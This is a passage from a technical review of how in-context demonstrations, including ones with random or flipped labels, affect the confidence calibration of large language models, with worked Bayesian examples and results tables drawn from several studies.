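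The rearranged form shows that MacroCE depends only on how much more confident the model is when it is right than when it is wrong, so raising the confidence of every answer by ten points doesn't change it. A model that gives all its answers the same confidence scores 0.5, even if its ECE is zero.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Fact-and-Reflection (FaR) Improves Confidence Calibration of Large Language Models*, varied the number of demonstrations given to text-davinci-003, a GPT-3 model from 2022. They tested it on StrategyQA, which contains yes-or-no questions that need some reasoning, and Web Questions, which contains questions with short factual answers. More demonstrations lowered ECE but not MacroCE. The researchers suggest a reason close to the explanation above, that demonstrations make the model more reliable on questions it can answer but may raise its confidence on very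 hard questions without helping it answer them.

In a hypothetical example, accuracy rises from 50% to 70%, while mean confidence rises from 85% to 90% on right answers and from 65% to 70% on wrong ones. Overall mean confidence then rises from 75% to 84%, so the gap between overall confidence and accuracy shrinks from 25 points to 14. MacroCE stays at 0.40. ECE would probably improve, even though users would see higher confidence on wrong answers.

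But the same result could arise even if the model did not become more confident in its wrong answers. If its confidence stays at 85% on right answers and 65% on wrong ones while accuracy rises from 50% to 70%, the gap between average confidence and accuracy shrinks from 25 points to 9, and MacroCE is again 0.40 throughout. The finding therefore shows that demonstrations didn't help the model's confidence separate right answers from wrong ones, but not that they made the model more confident in its wrong answers. Testing that would require following the same questions and looking at those the model gets wrong at every shot count.

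There are other reasons for caution. The two test sets held 229 and 100 questions. ECE and MacroCE also moved apart when Zhao, Zhang and colleagues changed the prompt in other ways, so the effect isn't specific to demonstrations. For example, a prompt that made the model answer its own follow-up questions lowered ECE from 30.3 to 26.0 (on a scale of 0 to 100) but raised MacroCE from 54.6 to 66.0. One of their printed MacroCE values is 106.3, which is impossible for an average of two errors that can't exceed 100. They may have added the two errors instead of averaging them, which would double the values but not change the direction of any trend.

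For newer models the evidence is indirect. Dhar and colleagues found that ECE got worse on When2Call while accuracy stayed level, so the change must have come from the confidence scores. If confidence rose rather than fell, the result would match what the explanation predicts for a task where demonstrations don't help.

### Some of the error is underconfidence

The main objection is that models are sometimes underconfident after seeing demonstrations. The clearest case is the one that looked worst for demonstrations, LLaMA on SST-2, where a single demonstration about doubled ECE to 0.163. Accuracy was 0.930. Because confidence can't exceed 100%, it can exceed accuracy in any bin by at most the share of wrong answers. Overconfidence can therefore contribute at most 1 − 0.930 = 0.070 to the ECE across all bins. At least 0.093 of the 0.163, more than half, comes from underconfidence, so mean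 confidence was at most 0.907, below accuracy.

The gap seems even larger on CB, a three-label task in which the model judges whether a text supports a statement, contradicts it or does neither. With eight demonstrations, Zhang and colleagues report an accuracy of 0.796 and a mean confidence of 0.577, which would make the model underconfident by 22 percentage points.

However, the paper reports an ECE of 0.181 for the same setting, which is impossible because ECE can't be smaller than the gap of 0.219. Another part of the paper gives a value of 0.359 for CB at eight shots, which is possible. The tables evidently don't all use the same probabilities.

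Rescaling could explain the mismatch between the CB confidence of 0.577 and the ECE of 0.181. The confidence may include words that aren't labels, as the AGNews confidences did, while the ECE may come from probabilities rescaled over the three labels. Rescaling would only have to raise mean confidence to 0.615, which would happen if about 6% of the probability lay outside the labels. The mismatch could also come from separate runs with different demonstrations.

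If rescaling is the reason, the model may have been quite sure which of the three labels was best, and rescaling would shrink its underconfidence or even turn it into overconfidence. The same doubt applies to the underconfidence on SST-2.

Overconfidence is easier to establish on hard tasks. On WildGuard, Phi-4-mini had an accuracy of 26.4% and an ECE of 0.465, with rescaled probabilities. Confidence can't fall below zero, so underconfidence can contribute at most 0.264 to the ECE, and at least 0.201 must come from overconfidence. There is therefore more overconfidence to explain on tasks like WildGuard than on SST-2, where a model that is right 93% of the time can have an overconfidence contribution of at most about 0.07.

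### Recognizing a task and learning it

Accuracy and confidence can move apart only if demonstrations affect them at least partly differently. Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, distinguish two ways a model can use demonstrations. In task recognition, the model recognizes a familiar task, such as judging sentiment, from the inputs and labels, and applies what it learned about that task in training. Which label goes with which input makes no difference. In task learning, the model learns the mapping from inputs to labels from the demonstrations, so it depends on how they are paired.

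One experiment isolated recognition by giving the demonstrations random labels. Another isolated learning by replacing the labels with arbitrary numbers, letters or symbols, reassigned for each prompt, and removing wording that revealed the task. Both experiments used 16 classification datasets and GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT models.

With random labels, accuracy was above chance even for small models but stayed largely flat with more demonstrations. The smallest GPT-3 model, with 350 million parameters, scored about 10 points above chance with eight demonstrations. With arbitrary symbols as labels, only large models kept improving with more demonstrations. With 16 demonstrations, the largest GPT-3 and OPT models matched their accuracy with the usual labels. The gains were smaller on inference tasks than on sentiment tasks.

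This suggests one way accuracy and confidence could diverge. Recognizing a task takes only a few demonstrations and could raise confidence almost at once, as on AGNews. Learning the task's particular mapping is slower and could keep raising accuracy afterwards. A model that has recognized the task but not yet learned the mapping might therefore be confident and wrong. But Pan and colleagues report only accuracies, so the link to confidence is a hypothesis.

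A model's confidence can keep changing after its accuracy has levelled off. Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, measured the model's prediction for each label in a long prompt, so a single pass gave a result at every number of demonstrations. They averaged over 500 random sets of demonstrations, so an unlucky set can't explain their curves. With Falcon models on SST-2, accuracy levelled off quickly, while entropy kept falling and log likelihood kept improving. The improvement in log likelihood means the extra confidence was on balance justified, as one would expect if the models had been underconfident. Kossen and colleagues also found that random labels raise entropy, so confidence can't depend only on recognising the task.

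Some evidence from inside models suggests that recognition and learning are separate processes. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) traces them to different attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of the text to another. Removing the recognition heads made task recognition collapse, while removing the learning heads mainly reduced accuracy. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, found that the two abilities compete during pre-training, and that stronger competition is associated with worse performance from demonstrations. Removing the learning heads and measuring whether confidence stays high while accuracy falls would test the explanation directly.

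### What an ideal learner would do

It helps to know how confidence should change as demonstrations are added. Bayes' rule gives an answer. An ideal Bayesian learner starts with a probability for each possible task. After every demonstration it multiplies each task's probability by how well that task predicted the label, then rescales the results to add up to one. Its prediction for a new question x, given demonstrations D, is an average over the tasks θ:

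$$P(y \mid x, D) = \sum_\theta P(y \mid x, \theta)\,P(\theta \mid D).$$

Suppose there are only two possible rules for labelling remarks like "Amazing." "Positive" is right 90% of the time under the usual rule and 10% of the time under a reversed rule. The learner starts with a probability of 80% for the usual rule, so its zero-shot confidence in "Positive" is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74%. One demonstration whose label matches the usual rule raises the probability of that rule to 97% and the confidence to 88%. A second raises confidence to just under 90%, and further such demonstrations cannot raise it above 90%.

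Most of the rise comes from the first demonstration, so a jump like the one on AGNews does not by itself show bad updating. Demonstrations remove uncertainty about the task, which statisticians call epistemic uncertainty. The remaining 10% is noise in the labels, or aleatoric uncertainty. An ideal learner therefore stays unsure about questions that the task leaves uncertain, however many demonstrations it sees. According to the explanation at the start of this section, language models fail to do this.

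In the example, the learner gives the zero-shot answer "Positive" with 74% confidence. That is too low if the usual rule holds, since the answer is then right 90% of the time, and much too high if the reversed rule holds, since it is then right 10% of the time. Averaged over the two rules with their starting probabilities, accuracy is also 74%. More generally, the learner answers with the most probable label, so if its starting probabilities match how often each task really occurs, accuracy and confidence agree on average over tasks at every shot count. They can still differ on a single benchmark, so a calibration error on one task doesn't prove that a model updates badly.

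But an error that comes only from bad starting probabilities should shrink as demonstrations are added. If the starting estimate is off by 20 points and counts for as much as ten demonstrations, the error after k demonstrations is 20 × 10/(10 + k) points, which is 10 points at k = 10 and 4 at k = 40. GPT-3's peak at eight shots on Natural Questions and the worsening on When2Call don't follow this pattern. An unlucky set of demonstrations could explain the GPT-3 result, but otherwise such curves suggest a problem in how the learner updates, or that the true task isn't among those it considers.

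### Do language models update this way?

In 2022, Xie and colleagues gave the idea a theoretical basis by showing that an ideal predictor trained on a certain mixture of random text sources would perform Bayesian inference over those sources when reading a prompt. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) stresses that this result doesn't cover arbitrary prompts in natural language. It also describes more recent work in which small Transformers, the type of network behind language models, come close to exact Bayesian predictions on controlled tasks. Whether large models do the same has to be tested, and tests have given conflicting results.

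*Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (2025) reports one of the more favourable results. Models started with biased expectations about coins and similar random processes, but once they saw examples, their predictions changed in a way consistent with Bayes' rule. Most of the remaining error came from those starting expectations.

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) reached the opposite conclusion in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, also partly with coin flips. They showed models a series of real flips, let them generate more, and compared the predictions early and late in the generated part. A model can't learn anything from data it has made up, so a Bayesian learner's early and late predictions must agree on average, a condition called the martingale property.

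With 50 real flips and 25 generated ones, most models passed, though GPT-4 failed for two of the three coins. With 100 generated flips, the models failed more often. When the data were draws from a bell curve, all the models except GPT-3.5 clearly failed. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both deviated on a simple task, written in words, about symptoms and diseases.

They also measured how uncertain each model was about the coin's bias by having it continue the series many times, estimating the bias from each continuation, and taking the spread of the estimates. For a fair coin, the spread of GPT-3.5's estimates was too narrow after few flips, which means it was overconfident when it had little data. With more data, the uncertainty of GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-7B shrank more slowly than a Bayesian learner's, while the largest GPT-3 model and Mistral-7B came closer to the Bayesian rate. The GPT-3.5 result is a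 controlled case of a model being too sure after too few examples, although it concerns uncertainty about a rate rather than confidence in an answer.

The coin-flip results conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. Most models handled real flips and short continuations reasonably well, and the larger failures appeared when they had to condition on long stretches of their own output. A prompt with demonstrations is closer to the case of real flips, but the order of the demonstrations can still affect predictions. A Bayesian learner that treats demonstrations as independent draws would ignore their order. Kossen and colleagues tested whether language models do the same by giving them equal numbers of examples with normal and reversed labels, either in blocks or alternating. The predictions differed between the arrangements, and the examples nearest the question had the most influence.

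Discounting old evidence would produce this pattern. *Large Language Models as Discounted Bayesian Filters* (2025) describes models as updating in a principled way but discounting older evidence, and attributes most of their prediction error to wrong assumptions about the data rather than to faulty updating. Discounting limits the combined weight of the demonstrations. If each one counts for 90% as much as the one after it, their total weight can never exceed that of 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 undiscounted demonstrations. Uncertainty about the task would then stop shrinking, which could be one reason calibration improves so little at higher shot counts.

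The newest of these tests, however, found that models generally violate Bayes' rule when they update in context. It appears in *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026), which checked whether models' beliefs were consistent with one another and whether they matched a known correct answer. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) argues that a Bayesian description can still be useful for a system that only roughly follows it. Such a description doesn't guarantee that the system's confidence will be right at any shot count.

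Making a model more coherent seems to improve its calibration. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) stabilizes predictions so that they have the martingale property, and reports better calibration on standard question-answering benchmarks with no loss of accuracy. This is the most direct evidence that incoherent updating causes part of the miscalibration, because the method changes the model's predictions rather than just observing them. The evidence isn't conclusive, because one version of the method samples many continuations, and averaging over them could make extreme probabilities more moderate even if the model didn't become more Bayesian.

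## Demonstrations with random labels

Suppose a prompt contains many film reviews labelled "Positive" or "Negative", and a randomly chosen 20% of the labels are wrong. The reviews are clear, so if every label were correct, a good learner would have no doubt about how to label a new review. With the wrong labels included, it should still choose the right sentiment, but with only about 80% confidence, because one label in five was wrong. More demonstrations should not raise its confidence, because they can't remove the noise in the labels, which is called aleatoric uncertainty.

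The same predictions, made with 80% confidence, can be well calibrated or underconfident depending on the test labels. If 20% of the test labels are also wrong, the learner's answers match them 80% of the time, so its calibration is perfect. If the test labels are all correct, every answer is right, so the learner is underconfident by 20 points and its ECE is 0.20.

More generally, let a be the accuracy against correct labels and ε the share of test labels that are wrong. With two labels, the measured accuracy is

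$$\tilde a = a(1-\varepsilon) + (1-a)\,\varepsilon = \varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)\,a,$$

where the term (1 − a)ε counts wrong answers that happen to match a wrong label. Solving for a gives (ã − ε)/(1 − 2ε), which turns a measured 80% back into 100% when ε = 0.2. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) estimates calibration error with the same kind of inversion. *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) corrects the accuracy of each bin, which requires only an estimate of the average label noise in that bin.

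Training a language model to predict the next token favours the 80% answer, because the next label in this prompt would match the review 80% of the time. Users usually want to know whether the review really is positive, so noisy labels in a prompt can make a model underconfident for their purposes even if it learns perfectly.

### Why accuracy can hide the effect

Random labels, which follow no rule, are the extreme case. In a balanced two-label task, half of them are right by chance, so if 40% of a prompt's labels are random, about 20% of all its labels are wrong.

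Random labels can greatly change an ideal learner's confidence without changing any of its answers. Suppose the learner assumes that the labels either follow the usual rule, which is right 90% of the time, or are random. Random labels are rare in ordinary text, so it initially gives the usual rule a probability of 99.9%. It then reads demonstrations, exactly half of which match that rule. Each match multiplies the odds of the usual rule by 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, and each mismatch multiplies them by 0.1/0.5 = 0.2.

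| Demonstrations | Probability of the usual rule | Confidence | Accuracy on correct labels | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.9% | 90% | 90% | 0.00 |
| 8 | 94% | 88% | 90% | 0.02 |
| 16 | 22% | 59% | 90% | 0.31 |
| 32 | under 0.01% | just over 50% | 90% | 0.40 |

The usual answer always stays slightly more probable than its opposite, so accuracy never changes. The learner's confidence falls to almost 50%, mostly between 8 and 32 demonstrations. The learner would therefore seem to ignore the labels if someone measured only accuracy, or measured confidence but stopped at eight demonstrations.

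### Accuracy with random labels

The best-known experiment on random labels measured only accuracy and similar scores. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) tested six language models with 774 million to 175 billion parameters, including GPT-3, on 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets. They used 16 demonstrations and replaced each demonstration's label with one drawn at random from the possible labels. They obtained each model's predictions in two ways, from the probability of each label given the input and from the probability of the input given each label.

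Random labels lowered most models' scores by 0 to 5 points. The average drop was 1.7 points on multiple choice and 2.6 points on classification, which was scored by macro-F1, a measure that gives every label equal weight. Other changes caused larger drops. Replacing the demonstration inputs with unrelated text lowered several models' scores by 3 to 16 points, and using random English words as labels lowered scores by 5 to 16 points when the models predicted labels directly.

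Demonstrations usually helped even when all their labels were wrong. With these labels, GPT-J kept 97% of the improvement from demonstrations on multiple-choice tasks. On classification tasks, its performance dropped by nearly 10%, but was still better than with no demonstrations. Min and colleagues concluded that demonstrations help mainly by showing the possible labels, the kind of input and the format.

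Their results show that the correctness of the labels often has little effect on which answer a model chooses. The experiments did not measure confidence, so wrong labels may still change it.

### Log likelihood and entropy with random labels

Kossen and colleagues repeated the experiment with measures that depend on the predicted probabilities. They tested ten models from the LLaMA, LLaMA-2 and Falcon families, all from 2023, on nine classification tasks. Their single-pass method again covered every number of demonstrations that fit in the prompt, up to 140 for LLaMA-2 on SST-2. They drew random labels in proportion to how often each label appears in the task's training set. Min and colleagues had found that random labels do less harm when drawn this way, so this choice can't explain why Kossen and colleagues saw larger effects.

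Log likelihood was almost always lower with random labels wherever a model did better than guessing with correct ones. For LLaMA-2-70B it fell by 0.51 on SST-2 and 0.80 on AG News. A fall of 0.51 multiplies the typical (geometric mean) probability of the true label by e^(−0.51) = 0.60, and a fall of 0.80 multiplies it by 0.45. These were not cases where accuracy held steady, as the differences between correct and random labels at the largest shot counts show:

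| Model | Task | Fall in accuracy (points) | Fall in log likelihood | Rise in entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-70B | SST-2 | 34.8 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| LLaMA-2-70B | AG News | 24.4 | 0.80 | 1.05 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | Subjectivity | 39.8 | 0.39 | 0.18 |
| Falcon-7B-Instruct | SST-2 | 3.6 | 0.13 | 0.21 |
| Falcon-40B-Instruct | Hate Speech | 0.8 | 0.02 | 0.20 |

The Falcon models behaved more like the ideal learner described above. On SST-2, Falcon-7B-Instruct lost only 3.6 points of accuracy, but its predictions became clearly less certain. On Hate Speech, the changes in accuracy and log likelihood for Falcon-40B-Instruct were within the statistical error, while the rise in entropy was about twenty times its standard error.

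That learner would have kept its accuracy, so it doesn't explain the large losses in the LLaMA rows. The losses may occur because small influences, such as the most recent labels, can decide a model's answer when its two label probabilities are nearly equal.

Prompts with only some random labels are more realistic than prompts with all random labels. Kossen and colleagues gradually raised the share of random labels for LLaMA-2-70B on SST-2. Log likelihood was already lower at 20%, the smallest share they tried, while accuracy stayed about level until the share reached 60%. About half of random labels are right by chance, so these shares correspond to roughly 10% and 30% wrong labels. The prompt with 20% wrong labels falls within this range, where the model's answers mostly stayed the same but it gave the true labels less probability.

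### Why the two studies disagree

Kossen and colleagues offer four reasons why Min and colleagues saw random labels have so little effect. The most important for calibration is that Min and colleagues did not use probabilistic measures, which are more sensitive to random labels than accuracy is.

Sixteen demonstrations may also be too few to show the full effect of random labels, since the effect grows with the length of the prompt. Min and colleagues varied the number of demonstrations and found mostly small losses, between 0.8 and 1.6 points. But they used GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters, and MetaICL, which has 774 million. MetaICL had also been specially trained on prompts with demonstrations, which Min and colleagues think taught it to ignore how inputs and labels are paired. Their test therefore doesn't show that the effect stays small in large models.

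Model size is one of the four reasons. Random labels affect larger models more, and GPT-3 was the only model in the earlier study with more than 20 billion parameters. The remaining reason is that a model that does little better than guessing has little accuracy to lose. Min and colleagues report that several of their models were not significantly better than guessing on many of the classification datasets.

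Newer evidence supports the claim that wrong labels make predictions less certain. In *Quantifying Aleatoric Uncertainty of In-Context Learning*, Chung, Song and colleagues (2026) varied the share of wrong demonstration labels and measured the rank correlation between that share and entropy. A correlation of 1 means that entropy always rises with the share of wrong labels, and 0 means there is no consistent relation. The correlation was positive for all five models on all five tasks.

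On multiple-choice questions about word meanings, the value was 0.18 for LLaMA-2-7B, 0.39 for LLaMA-2-13B and 0.73 for LLaMA-2-70B, which fits the claim about size. But the newer Qwen2.5-7B reached 0.74 with a tenth of the parameters of LLaMA-2-70B, so size isn't the only factor. On AG News, all five models were between 0.66 and 0.77.

A rank correlation doesn't show whether entropy rises by the right amount. Coin flips are a simpler test, because a coin that lands heads 75% of the time is like a label that follows the rule 75% of the time. *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* found that models update roughly correctly, but *BayesBench* (2026) reports that smaller models often stayed too close to 50% and larger ones often went too far toward 0 or 1. If large models did the same with noisy labels, they would answer with more than 80% confidence in the opening example. That would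 be overconfident if the test labels were equally noisy, but closer to the right confidence if they were clean.

Telling the model how many labels are wrong might be simpler, but the model may disregard that information. In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, models tended to disregard an explicit statement of the coin's bias and rely on the flips. This result may not extend to a stated rate of label errors.

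The effect of wrong labels depends on their position in the prompt as well as their share. *From Compression to Expression* (2025) found that accuracy is fairly robust to noisy demonstrations, but that wrong labels late in the prompt do more harm than early ones. Two prompts with 20% wrong labels each could therefore lead to different confidence, so a fair test has to average over the positions of the errors.

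### Why lower log likelihood need not mean worse calibration

Log likelihood depends on refinement as well as calibration, so random labels can lower it by worsening either one. Suppose that with correct labels a model is right 95% of the time at 95% confidence, which gives a log likelihood of −0.20. With random labels, it might be right 70% of the time at 70% confidence, or it might still be right 95% of the time but at only 55% confidence. Log likelihood is −0.61 in both cases, but ECE is zero in the first and 0.40 in the second.

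Random labels could improve ECE while making the model's confidence useless. *Learning Sign Language Recognition under Label Noise* (2026) describes a failed training run whose model gave almost equal probability to every answer and had an ECE of 0.0001.

The results of Kossen and colleagues do contain some indirect information about calibration. If a model's probabilities are accurate, its average loss (log likelihood with the sign flipped) equals its average entropy. For example, two-label answers at 80% confidence have an entropy of 0.50, and if 80% of them are right, their average loss is also 0.50. If only 70% are right, the loss is 0.64. For a group of two-label answers with confidence c and accuracy a, the difference works out to

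$$\text{loss} - \text{entropy} = (c-a)\,\ln\frac{c}{1-c},$$

which is positive for overconfidence and negative for underconfidence.

Random labels raised the loss (negative log likelihood) on both AG News and Subjectivity, a task of telling subjective from objective sentences, but they apparently moved confidence relative to accuracy in opposite directions. On AG News, entropy rose more than the loss for all ten models, which is a shift toward underconfidence. On Subjectivity, the loss rose more than entropy for all ten, which is a shift toward overconfidence. For one model on each task, the difference is within the statistical error.

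This comparison is only a rough guide because it shows the direction of the change but not the starting point. A shift toward underconfidence improves calibration in a model that was overconfident. The comparison also misses underconfidence when confidence c is near 50%, because ln(c/(1 − c)) is then close to zero. For example, the ideal learner in the table above ends up 40 points underconfident, yet its loss and entropy are almost equal.

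For LLaMA-2-70B on SST-2, the changes in entropy and accuracy are consistent with a move toward either overconfidence or underconfidence. With two labels, entropy runs from 0 at full confidence to 0.69 at 50% confidence, so the rise of 0.56 means that mean confidence fell by between 25 and 47 points. Accuracy fell by 35 points, which is within that range.

### The missing measurements

Apparently nobody has published the ECE or Brier score of a language model given demonstrations with randomly wrong labels. Work on calibration with demonstrations usually assumes that the labels are right. For example, if the demonstration labels were noisy, Dhar and colleagues' recalibration method would count some correct predictions as errors and could lower confidence too much.

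The missing experiment would take fairly little work, because the method of Kossen and colleagues already produces an answer and a confidence for every prediction, which is enough to compute ECE and the Brier score. Researchers would score each prediction twice, once against correct test labels and once against labels with the same error rate as the prompt. A model that learns the noise well should be calibrated on the noisy labels and underconfident on the correct ones.

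Khan and Misri (2026) found part of this pattern in a trained classifier. In *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, they fine-tuned Laya, a model with about 395 million parameters that chooses among named options. They replaced a share of the training labels with random wrong ones and left the test labels unchanged. Replacing 10% of the labels made no detectable difference to accuracy, while replacing 20% lowered it by 3.4 points and 40% by 8.7. The classifier was overconfident after training on the original labels, but its mean confidence was below its accuracy in every run with randomly replaced labels.

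These runs changed the model's weights, so they are not evidence about prompts. Khan and Misri also ran each noise level only once. Their training procedure used held-out examples with the same share of wrong labels to set the final confidence scale, and that step alone could have caused the underconfidence.

Misleading text in a prompt can also have the opposite effect. *NOVA* (2026) tested the confidence that models state when they answer from retrieved passages, some of which contradict the correct one. The models tended to commit to one answer about as confidently as they did without the contradiction, and their calibration became much worse. Contradictory passages differ from wrong demonstration labels because they can supply a specific wrong answer to the question, whereas a wrong label belongs to a different input. Still, the result is a reason to measure stated confidence separately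 from answer-token probabilities, because it may stay high when they fall.

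## Demonstrations with consistently wrong labels

Suppose a prompt labels every positive film review "Negative" and every negative one "Positive". These labels are all wrong, but they are as informative as correct ones because the review still determines the label. A model that learns the flipped rule can apply it with high confidence. A good learner should be unsure only until it has worked out which rule applies, whereas random labels should leave it unsure no matter how many it sees.

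### A learner with two rules

Take a learner that considers only two rules, the usual labels and the flipped ones. It starts with odds of 99 to 1 for the usual labels and assumes that 5% of labels are errors under either rule. A flipped demonstration then has a probability of 0.05 under the usual rule and 0.95 under the flipped rule, so each one divides the odds by 19. After k flipped demonstrations the odds for the usual rule are 99/19ᵏ. If p is the corresponding probability, the learner gives the true answer a probability of

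$$0.95\,p + 0.05\,(1-p).$$

The table shows the learner's scores on two sets of test labels, one that follows the usual rule and one that follows the flipped rule. Both sets contain 5% errors, the rate the learner assumes.

| Flipped demonstrations | Probability of the true answer | Confidence in the chosen answer | ECE on usual labels | ECE on flipped labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.01 | 0.89 |
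| 1 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.14 | 0.76 |
| 2 | 0.24 | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.19 |
| 3 | 0.06 | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.01 |

After three flipped demonstrations, the learner is as confident as it was at the start but gives the opposite answers. Its average confidence dips briefly and then fully recovers, so someone who recorded only that average would miss the reversal.

Even a learner that starts with odds of a million to one in favor of the usual labels should switch at the fifth flipped demonstration. Expecting more label errors delays the switch too. If the learner assumes 20% errors, each flipped demonstration divides the odds by only 4, so a learner starting at 99 to 1 switches at the fourth. *Beyond the Black Box* (2024) argues that language models adapt to flipped labels in a way consistent with Bayesian learning, but the measurements below fit this simple Bayesian learner poorly.

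### Calibration to the truth or to the prompt's rule

After three demonstrations, the learner is confidently wrong about the true labels but well calibrated to the prompt's rule. Which of the two is the right target for calibration depends on what the prompt writer intended. A company might deliberately use "Negative" for reviews that report no defects, in which case the right target is the flipped rule. If the labels were swapped by accident or by an attacker, the right target is the true labels. The demonstrations can look identical in both cases.

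Researchers differ on whether to score a model's answers against the rule shown in the prompt or against the truth. Dhar and colleagues define a task by the input–output pairs in the prompt, which suggests using the prompt's rule, while studies of misleading prompts usually use the truth. Other text in the prompt can help determine which target is appropriate. For example, an instruction to classify the sentiment of a review is evidence that the person wants the real sentiment, whatever the demonstrations show.

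The learner's probabilities match a mixture of the two targets. After one flipped demonstration, it gives the usual rule a probability of 84%, and its confidence is 81%. That confidence is 14 points too low if the usual rule holds and 76 points too high if the flipped rule holds. These errors cancel when weighted by 84% and 16%, so the confidence is right on average if 84% of such prompts come from people who want the usual labels and made a mistake, and 16% from people who want the flipped ones. Nobody knows the real proportions, and they surely differ between, say, a clean benchmark and a customer's spreadsheet.

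With two labels, one set of predictions is enough to check both targets. If a share a of the answers match the truth, a share 1 − a match the flipped rule. Since ECE is at least the gap between accuracy and mean confidence,

$$\mathrm{ECE}_{\text{truth}} + \mathrm{ECE}_{\text{flipped}} \;\ge\; |1-2a|.$$

A model that mostly follows one rule can't be well calibrated to both. If its answers are split about evenly between the rules, it hardly matters which rule is used to score them, because its accuracy is about 50% either way and any confidence well above 50% is overconfidence.

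### Flipped labels in LLaMA and Falcon models

None of the experiments described in the rest of this section reports an ECE or Brier score for flipped labels, against either target. Kossen and colleagues come closest, because they measured log likelihood and entropy as well as accuracy. They scored predictions against the flipped rule, so a model that followed its demonstrations counted as correct. These are the differences between correct and flipped demonstrations at the largest shot counts, for models from 2023:

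| Model | Task | Fall in accuracy (points) | Fall in log likelihood | Rise in entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-70B | SST-2 | 2 | 0.08 | 0.17 |
| LLaMA-2-70B | Hate Speech | 0 | 0.18 | 0.26 |
| LLaMA-2-70B | AG News | 51 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | SST-2 | 34 | 0.41 | 0.52 |
| Falcon-7B-Instruct | SST-2 | 63 | 0.70 | 0.37 |

On SST-2 and Hate Speech, LLaMA-2-70B applied the flipped rule about as accurately as the usual one, but less confidently. It did much worse on AG News. That dataset has four labels, which can't simply be swapped as a pair, so Kossen and colleagues shifted each label by one: "world" became "sports", "sports" became "business" and so on. This may be a harder rule to learn.

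Falcon-7B-Instruct mostly kept to the usual labels on SST-2. Its accuracy on the flipped rule was 63 points lower than its accuracy with correct demonstrations, so it was at most 37%.

Comparing loss and entropy, as was done earlier for random labels, also roughly indicates calibration to the prompt's rule. On SST-2, entropy rose more than loss for eight of the ten models, a shift toward underconfidence, although the difference was within statistical error for three of them. The two exceptions were the 7-billion-parameter Falcon models, which had lost the most accuracy. On Hate Speech the pattern was nearly reversed, and only the two largest LLaMA models moved toward underconfidence. So models that learned the flipped rule well tended to be underconfident about it. Those that didn't learn it were often overconfident in answers that contradicted dozens of demonstrations, though many of these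 answers were correct according to the true labels.

Entropy and log likelihood levelled off at worse values than with correct labels, so more demonstrations seemed unlikely to remove the remaining uncertainty. Kossen and colleagues conclude that demonstrations can't fully overcome preferences from pretraining. In the learner with two rules, the starting odds have no such lasting effect, because they matter less with every demonstration. Discounting older demonstrations wouldn't be enough to create a lasting effect. Even if the total evidence never exceeded that of ten demonstrations, the odds would still end up at about 60 billion to one for the flipped rule.

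Two further experiments support the idea that pretraining is responsible. In the first, models learned either assignment of the arbitrary labels "A" and "B" about equally well, more slowly than they learned the usual labels but faster than they learned flipped ones. The second used a new task, telling apart private messages written by two of the researchers. Flipping the labels made little difference, and the models could have had no strong preference for either labeling because the messages had never been public.

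Kossen and colleagues added instructions such as "flip the meaning for all answers" before the demonstrations. Some of these instructions improved predictions when there were few demonstrations, but none did at the largest shot counts. Correcting for prompt bias with the method of Zhao and colleagues didn't close the gap either.

### When the rule changes within a prompt

A prompt may also mix the two rules, for example if someone joined two files with opposite conventions. In the example, equal numbers of usual and flipped demonstrations cancel out, whatever their order, so the learner returns to odds of 99 to 1 and gives the true answer a probability of 94%.

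The models that Kossen and colleagues tested gave more weight to the demonstrations nearest the question, so they favored whichever labeling rule came last. The effect can depend on the length of each block. For LLaMA-2-70B on Hate Speech, the predictions differed significantly when the rule changed after 30 demonstrations, but less clearly when it changed earlier.

Discounting earlier demonstrations does fit this result. Suppose the learner gives each demonstration 90% of the weight of the one after it, and sees ten usual demonstrations followed by ten flipped ones. The flipped ones then outweigh the usual ones by the equivalent of 4.2 demonstrations, and the learner gives the flipped answer with 95% confidence. If the flipped ones come first, it gives the true answer with the same confidence. Both prompts contain the same examples, so the learner's high confidence is little indication of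 how consistent the evidence was.

### Model size and instruction tuning

In the best-known study of flipped labels, *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023), Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues gave models 16 demonstrations per label, flipped the labels on a growing share of them, and scored the models' answers against the correct labels. If a model follows fully flipped demonstrations on a two-label task, its accuracy should fall below 50%. The average accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% with correct labels to 22.5% with flipped ones. The original GPT-3 models fell no further than chance, even at 175 billion parameters. Google's PaLM fell as low as 31%, but its instruction-tuned versions, Flan-PaLM, never fell clearly below chance.

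Wei and colleagues concluded that large models can override what they learned in pretraining and that small models ignore flipped labels. Kossen and colleagues dispute both conclusions. They found that small models also changed their predictions and that large models still had some preference for the usual labels. Much of the disagreement comes from how the two groups measured overriding. Wei and colleagues counted a model as overriding its pretraining if it reversed most of its answers, while Kossen and colleagues also required it to be as confident as it would be with correct labels. Kossen and colleagues also gave LLaMA-2 up to 140 demonstrations, compared with 32 in the earlier study.

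Although Wei and colleagues did not measure confidence, their accuracies are low enough to put a limit on calibration. With two labels, the chosen label has at least half of the probability once the two are rescaled to add up to one. Mean confidence is therefore at least 50%, and

$$\mathrm{ECE}_{\text{truth}} \ge 0.5 - a$$

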